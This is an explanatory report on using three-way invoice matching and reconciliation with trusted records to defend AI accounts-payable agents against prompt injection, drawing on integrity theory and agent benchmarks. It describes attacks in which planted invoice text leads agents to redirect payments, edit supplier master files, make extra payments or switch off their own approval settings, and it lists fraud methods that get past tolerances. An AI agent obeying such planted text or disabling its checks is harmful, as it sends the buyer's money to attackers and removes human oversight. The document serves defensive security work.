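# Checking documents against trusted records as a defence against prompt injection

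## How invoice matching works and how injected content reaches an agent

In invoice matching, a company compares the figures on a supplier's invoice with its own records of the purchase before paying, to avoid paying for goods it did not order or never received. Accounting software now does much of this comparison, and software companies also sell AI agents that open the invoice, read it and prepare it for payment. An agent is a language model that completes tasks by calling tools, such as reading a file or sending a payment. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider puts text into a document that can change what the agent does next. Matching may help against this attack because the buyer's records are separate from the attacker's document.

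### One purchase, from order to payment

When a company buys 100 units of a part at $50 each, its purchasing department sends the supplier a purchase order stating the goods, quantity and agreed price. When the parts arrive, the buyer's warehouse staff count them and enter a goods receipt for 100 units. The supplier then sends an invoice for $5,000. The accounts payable department, which handles the company's bills, checks the invoice and pays it into the bank account already listed for that supplier in the supplier master file, the buyer's stored details of everyone it buys from.

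Real purchases often involve more documents. *Blockchain Based Accounts Payable Platform for Goods Trade* (Narayanam, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes an international shipment in which the supplier also issues a despatch advice, a notice of what it packed. The buyer's receiving team records any damage or shortfall, and accounts payable deducts the resulting claim from the bill of the supplier or carrier responsible.

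Who writes each document matters most for security. The buyer writes the purchase order and the goods receipt, while the supplier, or somebody posing as the supplier, writes the invoice. A trusted record is one that the document's sender could not write or change. Reconciliation means comparing the values in a document with one or more trusted records before acting. The best-known form is the three-way match, in which the buyer compares the invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt. The Washington State Auditor's Office calls the three-way match an industry standard in its *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021) for local governments and advises against dropping it to save time.

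### What the match compares

Narayanam and colleagues write the conditions for a match as inequalities. *Two-, Three-, and Four-way Matching*, a page from the manual for Oracle's payables software, gives the same conditions in words. Three-way matching keeps the conditions of two-way matching and adds one, and four-way matching keeps all of those and adds another.

| Match | Conditions | Record that supplies the figure |
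|---|---|---|
| Two-way | Invoiced quantity ≤ ordered quantity, and invoiced price ≤ ordered price | Purchase order |
| Three-way | Also: invoiced quantity ≤ received quantity | Goods receipt |
| Four-way | Also: invoiced quantity ≤ accepted quantity | Inspection or acceptance record |

The $5,000 invoice passes at every level if the buyer's inspectors accept the whole delivery. Suppose they reject four units as damaged. The three-way match still passes, since 100 units did arrive, but the four-way match fails, because 100 is more than 96. Narayanam and colleagues compute what the buyer can then claim back:

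claim = (invoiced quantity × invoiced price) − (accepted quantity × ordered price)

Here that is $5,000 − $4,800 = $200. They also split the claim by cause. A price overcharge counts as the price difference times the invoiced quantity, while missing or damaged goods count at the ordered price. When the supplier bills for no more units than the buyer ordered, these parts add up to the amount given by the formula above.

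Each condition sets an upper limit, so an invoice that bills for fewer units than the order, or at a lower price, passes. This makes sense for a control against overpayment, but a pass shows only that the invoice bills for no more than the buyer owes. The conditions do not cover who sent the invoice, what other text the file contains, or which bank account should receive the money.

Companies also mean different things by a match. In Microsoft's Dynamics 365 accounting software, a two-way match compares only unit prices, while a three-way match also compares quantities (Microsoft, *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation*). Another option compares only the totals (subtotal, discount, charges, tax, rounding and invoice amount), which takes less staff time but gives the least detail. A company can also turn off line-by-line matching or set a different rule for a particular supplier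 or item. Knowing that a company "does three-way matching" is therefore not enough to tell which invoices and fields its software compares.

Narayanam and colleagues use a single symbol, taken from the despatch advice, for both the quantity the supplier dispatched and the quantity the buyer received. This lets their system raise some claims before the goods arrive, and in honest trade the two numbers will usually agree. But the supplier writes the despatch advice, so a buyer who matches against it is checking the invoice against a record supplied by the invoice's sender. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* policy avoids this for goods that go through the university's receiving department by requiring a receiving report signed by the end user.

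### Tolerances, exceptions and the bank account

Most companies set a tolerance, a difference between invoice and record that they let through without review. In Microsoft's worked example, the tolerance is 5 percent and the order total is 100.00, so the software flags an invoice only when it exceeds 105.00. The default tolerance for unit prices is 0 percent. On the $5,000 purchase, a 5 percent tolerance would let through an invoice that is $250 too high.

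An invoice that fails the match becomes an exception, and a person has to resolve it. Oracle's software places a hold on the invoice, and someone must release the hold before the company can pay. Microsoft's customers can either require approval before anyone posts such an invoice to the accounts or choose a warning, in which case the user may post it anyway. The warning setting makes matching a weaker defence, since a failed match doesn't block the invoice by itself. Holds have a drawback too, because invoices with discrepancies often become past due and take significant resources to resolve, according to the Washington State Auditor's Office.

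The matching conditions don't cover the bank account, so it needs a separate check. The Auditor's Office recommends limiting who can add suppliers to the master file, and not giving that access to the clerks who process invoices. A clerk who gets a suspicious request should contact the requester directly, using contact details the office already holds. Some banks also offer a service that confirms who owns an account before money is sent. The general principle behind these measures is separation of duties, which means that no single user should be able to create, approve and process the same transaction.

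But the same guide recommends supplier portals, where suppliers log in and update their own bank accounts. The Auditor's Office rightly wants multifactor authentication on any such portal, because it lets suppliers change the master file. The stored account is still a trusted record for checking a forged invoice emailed by a stranger, but not one sent by somebody with the supplier's login, who could change the stored account to match.

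### How an agent handles the same invoice

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program that gives it a list of tools it may use. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the task is done. If the agent opens an invoice, the words on the invoice are added to the same text as the instructions from the company using it.

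Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes a system of this kind in the company's Business Central accounting software. When an email with a PDF attached arrives in a mailbox the agent monitors, text-recognition software extracts the contents, and the agent looks for the supplier in the buyer's files. It then drafts the invoice entry line by line, using the supplier's earlier invoices and the buyer's list of accounts, and a human supervisor can correct the draft. The agent selects buttons and fills in fields much as an employee would, guided by general instructions in ordinary language and the captions and data on each page rather than by a scripted route through the software.

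Microsoft requires human review at some of the points where a mistake would be costly. If the agent cannot find the supplier, a supervisor can tell it to create a new one from the details on the invoice, but the software blocks all processing for that supplier until somebody unblocks it. Microsoft notes that companies usually approve a new supplier and its bank account only after calling the supplier's finance department. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent produces drafts and never posts an invoice without human approval. Microsoft also says there that it tested the agent with malicious invoice content, but it gives no results. In a newer version of the overview, Microsoft says a buyer can keep the agent's mailbox hidden from suppliers, so that employees see invoices first and have a chance to spot fraud.

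Vendors are also moving towards less human review. Microsoft intends to make several of the review steps in its preview optional. Oracle advertises "near-touchless processing" in *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control*, with language models interpreting the supplier's document and mapping its contents to invoice fields. In a release plan that set a public preview for January 2026, Microsoft also described an agent that helps with the three-way match itself and uses AI to find the right order when the invoice has no unique reference to one. This is convenient, but it means that a model reads the invoice and then picks the record the buyer checks it against.

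### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 (a prompt is the text that a model receives). Early work mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4-based chat service and on applications they built for the purpose.

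Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, where the attacker leaves text on a website or somewhere else the system will later search, from active delivery, where the attacker sends the text, for example by email. Invoices usually arrive by active delivery, so anyone who knows the address of the accounts payable mailbox can send text to the agent. In an account of its own defences, Microsoft lists shared documents and tool call results as further channels. It also warns that planted text may be invisible to a person reading the document, and that a manipulated system may act with the user's permissions.

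Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant only for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the value separate so that the database never runs the value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent defence. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It has no separate mechanisms for processing instructions and data. In his example, a candidate hides text in a CV, and a recruiter's CV-scoring system approves the candidate for interview. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way that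 SQL injection can be.

Developers of current models mark text to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and they intend the model to use text marked as tool output but never obey it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels work as intended. They trained classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at an average of 85% with correct labels and 83% with all labels removed. When the researchers put the wrong label on the text, the classifiers' results followed the style of the writing instead of the label. The model therefore works out who is speaking largely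 from how the text sounds, which the writer of an invoice controls.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. An ordinary model represents a word with the same embedding (a list of numbers) whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data, so that the two differ from the first step of processing. Models with this change scored better on tests of separation, even without dedicated safety training. This seems like the right place to intervene, but it only makes a model less likely to obey a document, whereas a database can be made unable to run a value as a command. Companies that deploy agents therefore have to plan for cases where the model does obey. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Six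 months later, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used rankings of software security risks, still called it an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

### A planted instruction and a false value

An attacker who can alter the $5,000 invoice, or send a convincing copy of it, can do harm in two quite different ways.

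In one version of the attack, every figure on the invoice is correct, including the quantity (100 units), the price ($50 each) and the supplier's bank account. But the file also contains a planted instruction to the agent, such as to change the supplier's account in the master file or send purchasing data to an outside address. The attack works only if the agent treats this text as a command.

In the other version, the invoice contains no instructions but shows the attacker's bank account in place of the supplier's. An agent can pay into that account without mistaking data for instructions or disobeying anyone, and the money still goes to the wrong place. A human clerk could make the same mistake. A document with false data like this is a manipulated document, whether or not it also contains instructions. "Injected content" covers everything an attacker has placed in what the agent reads,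 including both planted instructions and false data.

A defence against one of these attacks can be useless against the other. A model that never mistakes data for instructions would still pay a false account, because the account number is data it is supposed to use. If the buyer's software compares the number with the master file, it catches the false account however the model interpreted the invoice. But that comparison doesn't detect an instruction planted in an invoice whose figures are all correct. The master file can be trusted only if such an instruction can't get the agent to edit it. If the agent replaces the supplier's account in the file with the attacker's, a later invoice that lists the attacker's account may pass the comparison.

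In practice the two threats overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. They read like routine business messages. OpenAI argues that screening incoming text for such attacks is much like trying to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. For a payment, the buyer's own records supply at least some of that context.

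OpenAI advises asking which controls a human employee would have in a similar situation, and building those. David C likewise puts more weight on limiting what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model, and he wants ordinary, deterministic code to set the limits. Microsoft explains that a deterministic defence can guarantee that a particular attack fails, whereas a probabilistic one only makes success less likely. People who pay bills already use matching as a control, and ordinary code can run it.

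When an agent reads a document that contains planted instructions or false data, how much harm reconciliation with trusted records can prevent depends on which values the records cover, whether a deceived agent can bypass the comparison or change what goes into it, and how many honest invoices the buyer is willing to delay. No published study appears to have placed a full three-way match between an agent under attack and a payment, then measured what got through. The available evidence is less direct and consists of theory, experiments on agents with narrower checks, and the experience of companies that match invoices every day but still sometimes pay criminals.

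## Theory: what comparing a document with a record can establish

Invoice matching and the theory that explains what it can achieve are both much older than AI agents. In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers studied integrity, the protection of data against improper changes. Ken Biba asked what a program may safely do after it reads untrusted data. David Clark and David Wilson based a model for computer security on the controls that businesses use against fraud. Norm Hardy explained how a program can use its legitimate permissions on behalf of the wrong person.

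### What a program may do after reading untrusted data

Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) was part of a US Air Force project to build a secure computer system. One threat he considered was a program that changes another program's behaviour by giving it false data, much as a manipulated document does to an agent. Biba gave every program and piece of data an integrity level. For data, the level depends on how much damage an unauthorised change could do. He then compared several rules for what a program may read and write.

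Under his strict integrity policy, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. The low-water-mark policy is more flexible. A program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the lowest data it has read. If il(s) is the program's level and il(o) is the level of the data, the program's level after reading is

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

and from then on it may change only data at or below that new level. Biba proved the same theorem for both policies: if information passes from one piece of data to another, through any number of programs, the last piece has an integrity level no higher than the first. The proof is short. After reading, each program's level is no higher than that of the data it read, and it can write only at or below its own level, so no step in the chain can raise the level.

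Anyone can email an invoice to an agent that has permission to pay suppliers, so invoices have a low integrity level, while payments and the supplier master file have a high one. Under strict integrity, the agent can't open the invoice. Under the low-water-mark policy, it can open the invoice but then can't pay it or edit the master file. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the low-water-mark rule to agents, so a model that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise a high-integrity action.

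This would stop planted instructions and false account numbers from causing payments, but it would also stop the agent from paying honest invoices. Biba noticed the same drawback in 1977. A program that read the wrong thing could lose the ability to change the data it needed, and could recover only by starting again.

His ring policy avoids this by keeping the levels fixed and letting programs read anything. Each program must validate what it reads before using it. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe this as trusting programs to process their inputs correctly. Young writes in *Modeling Integrity* that only strict integrity had much lasting influence. The ring policy, however, is the closest of the three to ordinary accounts payable work, in which a clerk reads an untrusted invoice, validates it against the order and the goods receipt, and then pays.

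A buyer can't trust an agent to do this validation, because the invoice may influence the model reading it. Separate code should do the comparison, and the payment should depend on the result.

### Accounting controls as a security model

Clark, of MIT, and Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued in their April 1987 paper that research on data security had served the military's need for secrecy at the expense of the integrity that businesses need. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting held in response that October, summarises their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

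A well-formed transaction is a controlled procedure for changing data. In double-entry bookkeeping, the classic example, a clerk can't edit a balance directly but has to make two entries that cancel out, so an error in one leaves the books unbalanced. Clark and Wilson also cover data that arrive from outside the system. For every possible input, a program that receives such data must either turn them into a valid internal record or reject them. An invoice is outside data, and the three-way match is part of the test for whether to accept it.

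Well-formed transactions keep the records consistent with each other, but consistent records can still be false. Clark and Wilson rely on separation of duty to keep the records in line with the real world. They use the example of a purchase, which they split into authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment. If a different person does each step, the records should reflect what happened unless some of those people conspire. If one person can do every step, that person can order from a fictitious company and pay it without any delivery, and the books will still balance.

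Their model also includes integrity verification, a separate procedure that confirms that the stored data are valid at the time it runs. Audits serve this purpose in accounting. An auditor can count the parts in the warehouse and compare the total with the books. This may uncover a false record that passed every check when the company paid, but the money may be gone by then.

An agent can undo separation of duty without anybody intending it. If the same agent raises orders, records deliveries and prepares payments, an attacker who deceives it once may be able to influence every record in the match. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies Clark and Wilson's principle to the information agents store for later use. Its proposed system gives a stored item more authority only when at least two independent sources support it. The sources must be independent by construction,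 meaning they use distinct authenticated channels or belong to different administrative domains. An invoice and a despatch advice from one supplier would count as a single source under this rule. Two copies of the same model are similarly doubtful as checks on each other's work, since they may share the same errors.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, by Norm Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates code so a computer can run it) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. The compiler also collected usage statistics. To let it save them, Tymshare gave it permission to write files in the compiler's directory, which also held the company's billing records.

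Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers whether the compiler should have checked the file name, and finds problems with each way of doing it. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to put output there. Refusing everything in its own directory would have blocked people with legitimate access to it. The billing file wasn't the only sensitive one, so a list of forbidden names would have needed constant updating. Tymshare's rules for opening a file eventually required fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

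Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to indicate which it was using. He calls such a program a confused deputy. His solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

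*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the software security company Semgrep, applies the same diagnosis to AI agents. The invoice case fits because the agent has the buyer's authority to pay and the invoice supplies an account number, just as the Tymshare user supplied a file name. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal definition of a program that is free of confused deputy attacks and related that definition to information-flow integrity, the field that includes Biba's rules.

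Hardy's solution suggests a stronger control than asking an agent to compare two account numbers. The payment tool could refuse account numbers and accept only a reference to an approved supplier in the master file. Ordinary code would then look up the supplier's account there. The money would go to the stored account whatever account the attacker put on the invoice, and a deceived agent couldn't change that by skipping a comparison. The buyer may still want to compare the two numbers, since a difference is a useful warning of fraud.

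The agent may still choose which approved supplier to pay, and how much. The stored account also needs protection. Hardy makes a similar point when he reminds readers who attempt a solution without capabilities that the statistics file needs protecting too.

### When agreement with a record is evidence

A match between an invoice and a record is evidence that the invoice is honest only if a dishonest one would probably have failed the check. If the sender can make a false invoice agree with the record as easily as a true one, a match is no evidence of honesty. For a match to be informative, the record has to be independent of the sender, authoritative for the field being checked, and current. The buyer also has to actually make the comparison.

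A comparison most clearly lacks independence when the sender supplies both the document and the record. GAO, the US federal government's audit office, considered whether officials could authorise payment after reviewing a vendor's invoice and the vendor's own delivery data, without first seeing evidence from a government official that the goods had arrived. The question arose from a review of how the Department of Defense paid for certain fuel purchases. Such data have the same weakness as a supplier's despatch advice, because both come from the party seeking payment.

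Independence can also fail when the buyer writes the record. An audit at Carnegie Mellon University found that staff in three business units had created 15.8% of purchase orders, worth over $9.2 million, after the invoice arrived. Someone who writes an order after seeing the invoice can copy its price and quantity, and the two will then match whatever the supplier charged. The record is therefore independent only if the sender could not write or change it and the buyer wrote it without relying on the document it is meant to check.

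The habit of creating purchase orders late can be hard to break. The Texas Comptroller (2024) repeated a finding about late purchase orders that auditors had first raised with the same university in August 2013. University of South Florida's *After the Fact* describes a rule that flags an invoice as an exception if it is dated before the order. This is a sensible check on careless staff, but a dishonest supplier can choose the invoice's date, so it would be safer to use the time the buyer received the invoice. An agent that filled in a missing order from the invoice would automatically create the same empty match, because the order would be copied from the document it was meant to check.

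A case in the Journal of Accountancy illustrates the remaining conditions. Jenny prepared payments at a company founded by Kevin and Ivan. She sometimes entered her sister's bank account in place of a supplier's and sent the payment to Ivan, who approved it without looking at the invoice. A couple of weeks later, when Ivan was away, she submitted the same invoice to Kevin with the supplier's account. Kevin always compared the payment with the invoice, and the two matched.

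Kevin's method works against Jenny because the supplier, not Jenny, wrote the invoice. It would not work against an outsider who forged the invoice, because Kevin would be comparing the attacker's account number with itself. Whether a record is authoritative therefore depends on the field being checked and on who might be lying. The purchase order is authoritative for the price and the goods receipt for the quantity delivered, but neither is authoritative for where to send the money.

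Kevin's check also shows why the record has to be current. He compared a genuine invoice with correct bank details, but the company had already made a payment for that invoice, to Jenny's sister. The DoD Inspector General's *Overbilling* describes a contractor who changed the dates on legitimate invoices and sent them again, collecting two or more times for the same goods. Such an invoice can match a real order and delivery. To catch it, the buyer needs records of how much of the order it has already paid for.

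Computer security has an equivalent problem. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, analyses a device that issues one-time passwords and keeps a counter so that it never issues the same one twice. If the device stores the counter on an untrusted computer, an attacker can replace it with an old copy. Encrypting and authenticating the file doesn't help, because the old copy is genuine. The device can fix this by keeping the counter's version number in memory that an attacker can't roll back.

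Ivan's approvals fail for a simpler reason. He didn't make the comparison. A company's procedures can also allow payment without a comparison. In GAO's *Payment Processing* (1997), the Department of Energy asks whether it may use "negative confirmation" for lower-cost purchases from familiar vendors. Staff would write to the payment office only if there was a reason not to pay an invoice, and the office would otherwise treat the goods as received. But the office couldn't distinguish an employee who had checked the delivery and found it complete from one who had never checked, because neither would write.

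When a model makes the comparison, it may answer "match" without comparing anything. Dongol studied recorded attempts from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts telling a model to grant access only to someone who gives a secret code. One 18-character input got into 43 accounts that used 36 different codes. Dongol chose these accounts as examples, so they don't show how often such attacks work. In a replay where an ordinary program compared the input with the stored code, the attack failed against all 43 accounts.

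Dongol proposes the same repair for a customer support agent that has to check a customer's identity. The model no longer sees the stored credential and only extracts the one in the customer's email. Ordinary code then compares the two. In an accounts payable system, a model could likewise read the price, quantity and account from the invoice, and code could compare them with the records. An attacker might still influence what the model extracts, but the extracted values would have to pass the comparison.

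Even a perfect comparison establishes only that the invoice agrees with the record. Biba deliberately put the same limit on his definition of integrity, which requires consistent behaviour according to some standard but doesn't imply that the standard is good.

### The $5,000 invoice, altered in six ways

The table uses the order for 100 parts at $50 each to show which attacks the three-way match stops. Auditing guides already describe most of the changes it lists, and the planted instruction is specific to agents. Unless the table gives a different figure, the buyer allows no tolerance and received all 100 parts.

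| What is false or added | Amount billed | Result of the three-way match | Direct loss if the buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of $55 | $5,500 | Fails on price | $500 |
| Quantity of 120 | $6,000 | Fails on quantity | $1,000 |
| Price of $51, with a 2% tolerance | $5,100 | Passes | $100 |
| Changed bank account | $5,000 | Passes | $5,000 |
| False goods receipt for 100 parts | $5,000 | Passes | Up to $5,000 |
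| Planted instruction unrelated to payment | $5,000 | Passes | None from the payment itself |

Matching is meant to catch overcharges like the $55 price. In the DoD Inspector General's scenario, the contractor raised its prices above the contract and the agency didn't notice. The agency's supervisors had allegedly been approving invoices without examining the costs. The claim formula from Narayanam and colleagues gives (100 × $55) − (100 × $50) = $500, all of it from the price increase. The increase is 10%, so software would flag it even under the 8% tolerance in Microsoft's *Examples: Three-way matching policies*.

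The quantity of 120 fails two checks, because the buyer neither ordered nor received that many. Microsoft's *Three-way matching* treats any difference between the invoiced quantity and the matched receipts as an error, which is stricter than checking only for an excess. Narayanam and colleagues would classify the whole $1,000 claim as excess delivery. A company using Microsoft's two-way match, which compares only prices, would miss the excess quantity.

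At a price of $51, the same formula gives a claim of $100, so the software has enough information to detect the overcharge. It still accepts the invoice because the $1 difference is exactly 2% of the $50 order price. A supplier who learned the limit could charge up to it on every order, but if the quantities are right, the buyer would lose at most 2% of the order's value. With the 8% tolerance in Microsoft's example, it could lose up to $400 on this order. In some software, purchasing managers can also override exceptions, as Sage Intacct's *Match tolerances overview* explains, and the tolerance does not limit the loss on an invoice they approve this way.

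The changed bank account is much more serious, and the three-way match misses it because the matching conditions don't cover the account. An internal audit checklist from the University of Toledo lists details for staff to check, including the supplier's name and code, quantities, prices, arithmetic, payment terms and order reference, but not the bank account. Catching the change therefore depends on the separate check against the master file.

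Attackers can respond by trying to change the master file. In a Deloitte teaching case about an invented company, a fraudster sends a change-of-account form from an email domain that differs from the supplier's by one hyphen. The company updates its records and sends about $3 million to the wrong account. AGA's *Accounts Payable (Disbursements)*, a fraud guide for government accountants, recommends that an authorised signatory at the supplier submit any change and that a signatory at the agency approve it. AGA and the Washington State Auditor's Office both want to keep the people who process invoices away from the master file, and an agent that reads invoices should arguably have no more access than they do.

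A false goods receipt entered on the buyer's side defeats the match. Suppose the warehouse records 100 parts when fewer arrived, or none. The invoice, order and receipt all agree, and the buyer pays for parts it doesn't have. GAO's 1995 *Title 7* letter tells agencies to authorise payment only after matching the goods received and accepted with those ordered, but this check doesn't help if the receipt is false. AGA's warning signs include the same person signing the purchase order and the receipt, which is the lack of separation that worried Clark and Wilson. A stock count may reveal the missing parts later. An agent that reads supplier emails therefore shouldn't also be able to enter goods receipts.

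The planted instruction changes none of the figures in the match, so stricter tolerances or a fourth matching document would not help. The harm comes from another action, which the matching software never examines.

### Checked values and unchecked actions

Dongol compares a real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan and uses untrusted documents as data, but never obeys instructions in them. The real agent has what he calls relative integrity if an attacker can only make it do things that some document could also make the reference agent do.

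His example is an agent asked to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. He considers an ordinary invoice and three with planted instructions, which the agent obeys. If the instruction is to change the payee, the agent still has relative integrity, because the attacker could have got the same payment from the reference agent by putting their own name in the invoice's payee field. But if the instruction is to make an extra payment or delete Bob's email, the agent lacks relative integrity, because the reference agent makes one payment and deletes nothing, whatever is on the invoice.

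Reconciliation is therefore well suited to detecting the changed payee, which is a value the buyer can compare with a record. Deleting an email is an action, so it gives the buyer no value to reconcile. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) similarly lists instruction integrity and data-flow integrity as separate conditions that a secure agent must meet, along with judgment and tool integrity.

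Dongol examines a test case in which a bill tells the agent to pay the attacker as well as the biller. Allowing payments only to a list of known billers blocks this, and he proves that it blocks any injected payment to an account off the list. It doesn't block a second payment to a biller on the list. Matching each payment to an order, and recording how much of the order the company has already paid, could block that too, if the agent has no other way to pay.

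That proviso matters because a deceived agent may be able to bypass the check or switch it off. Dongol also analyses a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which normally needed the user's approval to run commands but could freely edit files, including the one that held the approval setting. Text in a source file got the agent to turn approvals off and then run a command. In accounts payable, the equivalent would be an agent that can't pay a mismatched invoice but can raise the tolerance or edit the master file. The MITRE report requires any mechanism that enforces a policy to control every access and to be safe from tampering, and a matching system that an agent can reconfigure meets neither requirement.

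Once the agent reads anything untrusted, Dongol's most general defence takes away every tool that a planted instruction could make the agent call. This prevents both the extra payment and the deletion, but it also stops the agent from paying the honest bill, as Biba's low-water-mark policy would. A buyer could instead keep the payment tool, have ordinary code match each invoice against trusted records before the agent can pay it, and remove the tools that paying an invoice doesn't require. The agent then couldn't delete emails or edit supplier records, even if it obeyed every word of the document.

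## Experiments on attacks: how often agents act on injected or false content

How much a buyer gains from reconciliation depends partly on how often an agent acts on a hostile document, and on whether the attacker can make the agent take a new action or only change a value. Researchers study this in simulated offices, banks and shops.

### How a benchmark tests an agent

Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark (a shared set of tests) that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. AgentDojo started with 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, covering office work, banking, travel booking and the workplace chat program Slack.

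In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent has to read the file to find the amount and the payee, then call the payment tool. In the attacked version, the bill also contains the attacker's text. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that AgentDojo places such text where untrusted data would naturally appear, within realistic content. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the simulated bank to see whether the attacker's payment went through. The benchmark's developers also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, because an attack may fail simply because the agent can't carry out the action.

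The main result is the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that never did anything would have the best possible rate, zero, so researchers also report clean utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the bill task makes some defences look better than they are. The agent can plan both steps, opening the file and sending the money, before it reads the bill, so a defence can block every other step and still let the agent finish. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. The documents also contain few useful instructions, so a filter can delete every instruction it finds without stopping the agent from completing the task. Real invoices often contain legitimate instructions, such as a request to quote a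 reference number.

Li and colleagues' own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, software development and daily life. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, versus about 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each task requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Planted text appears only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a website's advertising banner. That restriction matters less for invoices, since the attacker may write the entire document.

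Defences that did well on AgentDojo did badly here. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no defence, the attack success rate was 37.8% and clean utility was 53.3%. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, cut attack success to 1.7% but also cut clean utility to 10.0%. With another filter, PromptGuard2, clean utility was 60.0%, but under attack the agent completed only 20.8% of users' tasks, because the filter threw away the whole document whenever it detected an injection. An accounts payable department using such a filter might lose a genuine invoice along with the instructions someone had planted in it.

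On AgentDyn, Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had the best balance of utility and security. It completed 55.0% of tasks when no attack was present, and 9.0% of attacks against it succeeded, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AgentDyn's attacks are weak against the newest models, which have probably seen the standard attack in training.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

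AgentDojo's standard attack uses the same wording against every defence, but a real attacker can change the wording after a failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew the defence and had plenty of computing power. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

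Two of the defences rely on wording alone. Spotlighting marks sections of the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted material, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, the static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition in which over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

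These attackers had advantages that a thief might lack. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that the results depended partly on human experts and on internal scores from the defences. They also note that none of the 12 defences restricted the agent's actions from outside the model. Reconciliation in ordinary code does restrict those actions. The results of Nasr and colleagues are therefore a reason to distrust filters and carefully worded prompts, but they don't show how well a payment check would hold up.

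AutoDojo automates a cheaper attack. A separate language model proposes a text, the system tries it on the defended agent, and the model revises it, for six rounds in all. The attacker can't see the agent's reasoning or find out which defence is in use. It learns only how many times each text has worked, much as a thief could count the payments arriving in an account. If C is the set of user tasks that involve reading the same document, the score of a text x is

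S(x) = number of tasks in C in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal after reading x

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five main models, using 389 AgentDojo cases from banking, travel and Slack. The table shows the results for eight of the defences on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model. It omits CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where the details of an action may come from and which Ma and colleagues consider the most robust of the ten.

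| Defence | How it works | Clean utility | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Warns the model before each document | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Removes suspicious sentences | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Removes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
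| ProtectAI | Removes suspicious sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
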